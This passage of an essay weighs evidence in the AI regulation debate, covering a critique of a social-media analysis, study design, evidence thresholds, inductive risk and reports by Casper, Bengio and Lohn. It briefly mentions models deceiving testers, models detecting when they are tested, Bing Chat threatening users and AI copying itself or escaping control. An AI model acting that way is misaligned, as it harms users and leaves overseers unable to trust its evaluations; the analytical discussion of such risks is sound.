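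Tyler Johnston made the accusation in the other direction. For an analysis that Model Republic published on 25 September, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X with the help of AI tools. He searched for keywords, picked out dozens of accounts promoting the backlash against AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. He found that the attacks spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

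Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that work for it. They included Andreessen's firm a16z, the network Leading the Future and the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He concluded that people who accuse safety advocates of running a well-funded influence campaign are taking part in one themselves. He also noted that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

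Johnston takes a side in this debate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, introduced him on its podcast as executive director of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. OpenAI has subpoenaed the group. The Midas Project lists Model Republic among its initiatives and says it aims to "counter corporate propaganda". Johnston's allegiance is a good reason to examine how he chose the posts, though it doesn't make his analysis wrong, and anyone can look up the posts.

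He looked only for people who were attacking AI safety, so his sample can't show whether their attacks were more common, or more personal, than attacks by safety advocates on a16z. Searching for phrases like "doomer cult" also finds the rudest critics and misses the polite ones, which will make the whole camp look worse than it is.

The spike in attacks after Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. If people wrote 2,000 posts a day about AI safety before he resigned and 20,000 a day afterwards, and 5% were attacks throughout, the number of attacks would rise from 100 a day to 1,000 without anyone organising them. Johnston cites polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the past year, so some increase of this kind must have happened. Attacks as a share of all posts would be more useful evidence, and better still would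 be signs of coordination such as many accounts using the same unusual wording within minutes of each other.

The category about liability law is also doubtful. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and fought the big technology companies, wrote that month that there is "no AI exemption" from existing law. She also supported new efforts, so she wasn't proposing existing law as a substitute for them. But someone who does think existing law is enough is making a policy argument, and counting that argument alongside "doomer cult" inflates the number of attacks.

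Crozier had linked the groups that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies, using much the same reasoning that Johnston used to link those groups' critics to the industry, so the two articles are well suited to the reversal test. A reader who finds one article convincing and the other a smear should be able to point to a difference in the evidence. There may be such a difference, because an account that belongs to a company's own political group has a closer tie to the industry than a charity has to a company whose friends donate to it. But readers should look for that difference before deciding which article to share.

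### How to compare both camps

A fairer study would choose the commentators and findings before collecting any posts. The researchers could list 160 commentators who wrote about AI policy during the previous year, with 40 for each combination of belief about loss of control and stance on regulation. A separate team would assign them to these groups based on their older writing, so that their reactions to the chosen findings couldn't affect the assignment.

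The two camps would then agree on six pairs of findings, each with one alarming and one reassuring result reached by similar methods. METR's two studies from 2025 could form one pair. Researchers would collect everything the commentators published about each finding within two weeks, searching for the finding's name rather than for insults. They would also record when a commentator said nothing, because ignoring an unwelcome study is easier than rebutting it.

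Before anyone classified the comments, an assistant would black out the names and the direction of the result. "Sixteen programmers are far too few to show that AI slows people down" would become "sixteen programmers are far too few to show this". Coders from both camps would then mark whether the writer had accepted the finding, criticised its methods, attacked its source or ignored it. Researchers usually measure how well two coders agree with a statistic called kappa:

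κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the coders agreed on 85% of the comments and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa would be 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7, which most researchers would find acceptable. Statisticians who had seen each study's methods but not its results would rate its quality, so that commentators wouldn't look biased for criticising a weak study.

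For each commentator, the researchers would calculate the share of unwelcome findings whose methods or source the commentator attacked, then subtract the same share for welcome findings. A commentator who attacked 40% of the unwelcome findings and 20% of the welcome ones would have a gap of 20 points. Comparing the average gap in the concerned and sceptical camps would show whether one camp applies a double standard more than the other.

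Comparing people within a camp would help answer the harder question of whether views on regulation affect how people treat evidence. Evidence that AI can escape human control threatens both the beliefs and the preferred policy of a sceptic who opposes regulation. For a sceptic who wants regulation, such as Karpf or Newport, the same evidence challenges his belief about AI but supports his policy. If dislike of regulation matters, sceptics who oppose it should attack alarming findings more often than sceptics who want it. If both groups attack them equally often, their shared belief about AI is the likelier explanation. The researchers could make the same comparison among people who fear loss of control, using reassuring findings.

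With 40 people in each group and a dozen findings, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 16 points between the average gaps of two groups, or somewhat more if people in the same group vary a lot. They would miss a smaller double standard. They would also have trouble filling one group, since few prominent people both fear losing control of AI and oppose strong regulation. They could not assign anyone's politics at random, so sceptics who oppose regulation might differ from the others in other ways, such as how much they already distrusted METR.

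## How much evidence should regulation wait for?

A person can want more proof of danger before backing a ban on AI systems than before backing a register of accidents without applying a double standard. A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken register, so it makes sense to be surer of the danger before supporting a ban. People's views on policy can properly affect how probable a harm must be before they would act, but shouldn't affect how probable they think it is.

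### The evidence threshold

An evidence threshold is how probable a harm must be before a given person thinks action against it is justified. In the simplest version, a person should support a rule if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm if nobody passes the rule, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the rule would prevent, and C is the cost of the rule. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the threshold:

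p > C ÷ (L × r)

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1,000 billion and a licensing law would prevent a fifth of that loss. Nora thinks the law would cost $10 billion. Omar cares more about the medicines and businesses it would delay, so he puts the cost at $40 billion. Both think the disaster has a 10% chance of happening.

| | Cost of the law | Threshold | Expected saving at 10% | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
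| Nora | 10 | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% | 20 | For |
| Omar | 40 | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% | 20 | Against |

They agree about the danger but disagree about the law, and neither is biased. Omar can calculate how much more evidence he needs. Raising his probability from 10% to 20% means raising his odds from 1:9 to 1:4, so any finding with a likelihood ratio above 2.25 would change his mind about the law.

Either of them goes wrong by setting p to fit the policy they want. Omar does this if he reads a report that should raise his estimate to 25% but stays at 10% because he can't stand the law. Nora does it if reassuring tests should lower her estimate to 3% but she stays at 10% to preserve her case for the law.

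Bias can also affect estimates of C, the cost of complying with a law, and r, the share of harm it would prevent, since both are partly questions of fact. But C and r can properly change with the proposed remedy, whereas p can't, because it is the chance of harm without any new rule. The change of remedy therefore doesn't justify thinking disaster is likely when discussing liability but unlikely when discussing licences.

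The value of r explains why some people who are very worried about AI oppose a pause. If they expect a pause to put less careful developers in the lead, they think r is close to zero or negative, and then no value of p would justify a pause.

This calculation is harder to apply to extinction. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, Omar's threshold falls to 0.02%, below the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave after eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration. The same multiplication could justify expensive precautions against almost any catastrophe someone can describe. With such small probabilities, the decision depends almost entirely on r, and it is very hard to know whether a law would make a risk of 0.02% smaller or larger.

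### Should scientists weigh the cost of being wrong?

The formula seems to leave p to scientists and the rest to politics, a division philosophers have debated since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

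Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The best-known objection to Rudner's argument is Jeffrey's (1956). In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, he denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. This may be good enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor vaccinating a child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both the probability and let them decide. On this view, an AI researcher should tell Nora and Omar "10%" and say nothing about licences.

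Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious problems for his own view. He also admitted that physics textbooks don't print a probability next to Maxwell's equations.

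A more practical difficulty is that experts can read the same evidence differently. Heather Douglas illustrates this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The paper industry had asked for the 1990 count, in which seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards.

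A pathologist who treats doubtful growths as harmless will miss some cancers, which leads to too little regulation, while treating them all as cancer leads to too much. Hiding which rats had eaten the most dioxin would normally help, but the pathologists could tell from other visible damage to the livers. Douglas concludes that they had to consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. An official who sees only the final count can't make that judgment for them.

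People who test AI models face the same choice. If a model clearly deceives its testers in 20 of 1,000 runs and does something ambiguous in another 60, the laboratory could report a deception rate of 2% or 8%. A follower of Jeffrey would tell it to publish both figures along with the transcripts, which seems right in this case. This approach is less practical when researchers have made hundreds of small decisions about how to build the test. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

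Douglas tries to keep this from seeming to permit the bias that people in the AI debate accuse each other of. She lets values decide how much evidence is enough, but never count as evidence themselves. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, quotes her slogan: "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." He gives the example of a scientist who has to say whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea. The harm of moving families unnecessarily is a reason to want good evidence before accepting that the coast will collapse, but it has no bearing on whether it will. Douglas's distinction is much the same as the one between C and p.

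When several people handle the evidence in turn, they can allow for the same fear twice. For example, a cautious researcher might count every ambiguous test run as deception, and a cautious minister who doesn't know this might then set a low threshold for regulation because a disaster would be terrible. Researchers could avoid this by saying which way they leaned on doubtful cases. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

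Lewens doubts that values can always be kept out of the evidence, because some hypotheses mix facts with values. "This model is safe enough to release" is one, because it depends on both how often the model does harm and how much harm is tolerable. A person can use a good ethical argument to judge how much harm is tolerable without engaging in wishful thinking. But the claim that a model can copy itself to another computer is purely factual, so a person's values give no reason to believe or doubt it.

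### The case for waiting

People who want strong evidence before AI is regulated often ask for "evidence-based" rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them but disagrees with their position. When California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. They also worried about unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

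Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wants lawmakers to keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

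Bommasani's condition follows from the formula, because a more committal policy does more harm if it turns out to be a mistake. Laws are also hard to repeal. Suppose the licensing law would do 10 units of harm if legislators repealed it as soon as it proved useless, but 40 if it stayed in force for decades because nobody got round to repealing it. Then Nora and Omar may disagree only about how likely legislatures are to repeal a useless law.

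Early rules can also go out of date quickly. Some apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers questions, which training thresholds don't count.

Casado's condition is weaker because he doesn't say how well lawmakers must understand the marginal risk, so nobody can tell when they understand it well enough. The objection to estimating probabilities applies to both sides. If nobody can say that the probability is above 5%, nobody can say that it is below 5% either, so the lack of data doesn't by itself favour leaving the law alone. It does favour measures that are useful over a wide range of probabilities, which is roughly why Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise resilience.

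### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies disclose what suits them. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but may miss one that describes the group in subtly less flattering words. Unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth.

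Casper and colleagues also point out that the industry pays for much of the research and that tobacco and oil companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. A note added later says that several had unlisted affiliations but doesn't name them. The writers should have disclosed these ties, but readers can still judge the argument on its merits.

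Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

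Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study the risks, and developers would register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and have outsiders assess the risks. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Much of the list concerns documents because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company.

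The example of Nora and Omar shows why opponents of a licensing law might still want a reporting rule. Suppose the reports would contain a serious warning with probability 0.8 if the disaster is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. A warning would then raise p from 10% to 31%, enough for Omar to support the licensing law. Without a warning, p would fall to 2.7%, and Nora would drop her support. There is a 26% chance of a warning altogether, and an 8% chance of a warning followed by a real disaster. If they pass the licensing law only after a warning, its average net benefit is

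0.08 × 200 − 0.26 × C

| | Best choice without reports | Net benefit | Net benefit with reports | Value of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (C = 10) | Pass the law | 10 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Omar (C = 40) | Don't pass it | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If the reporting rule costs 1, both should support it, and Omar gains more from it than Nora does. This assumes the warning comes in time. If half the danger would arrive before the reports, waiting for them would be worth less than 6 to Nora, so she should pass the licensing law at once. The reports would then come too late to help Omar.

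Critics might say that 15 such requirements would be a heavy burden or would lead to harsher laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, and that any harsher laws would follow because the information had persuaded lawmakers. The second reply is convincing only if the information is balanced. A register that recorded every accident but not how often people used AI safely would be another lopsided sample. The list does include reports on how people use the models, so a government could collect both.

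In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that Britain and the United States had fully met only one of the 15 goals, which was to set up an institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the European Union and the United States were among the jurisdictions that had begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They thought it was too early to know how useful these measures would be.

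### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. Their report is the second edition of a review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it recommends no particular policy. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor helped to write it, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people who disagree about how long to wait worked on a common description of the problem.

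They trace the dilemma partly to gaps in science. Developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. They also trace it to companies knowing much more about their models than governments do. Outsiders can seldom repeat the companies' work, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The best models also improve from month to month, while major laws take years to pass.

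One response is to make rules easier to change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, say what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. If governments did this, a mistaken rule would do less harm, and everyone would need less evidence before supporting regulation. People who want to wait may doubt that governments would revise their rules.

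Adding an expiry date to a proposed law would help show people's real reasons for supporting or opposing it. Someone who opposes a licensing law because bad laws last for ever should mind it less if it lapses after three years unless legislators renew it. If they oppose it just as strongly, permanence wasn't their main reason. Likewise, someone who calls the law a precaution until better evidence arrives should accept the expiry date.

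### Stating ignorance without a single probability

All these calculations need a value for p, and a single number can hide how little anyone knows. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes an alternative in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. Someone going by those three sides might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star only to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance about the three unseen sides.

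Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, in which the concerned group's initial estimate was 250 times the sceptics'. He shows that the two groups could in theory have given those estimates even if they agreed completely on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe was.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
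| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

To get the probability, Lohn divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, leaving out the ignorance. In this example, the groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think that is what happened. Nobody asked the groups, but judging by the arguments they gave, he expects that the concerned group saw strong evidence for a catastrophe and the sceptics saw strong evidence against it.

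The method has problems, several of which Lohn admits. Different ways of combining experts' answers can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Experts also have less practice estimating Belief than estimating probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate.

The figures also can't be put straight into the formula. With a threshold of 20%, a minister who looked only at Belief would hardly ever act against an unprecedented danger, and one who looked only at Plausibility would nearly always act. Values can therefore properly influence the choice of how to treat ignorance too, but that choice gives people another way to favour the policy they want. A sceptic who says there is no evidence that AI will escape human control and a campaigner who says nobody can rule it out may both be right, because the sceptic is talking about Belief and the campaigner about Plausibility. Lohn suggests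 that policymakers ask every expert how strong the evidence is both for and against a catastrophe, which would make the sceptic and the campaigner each give the figure they had left out.
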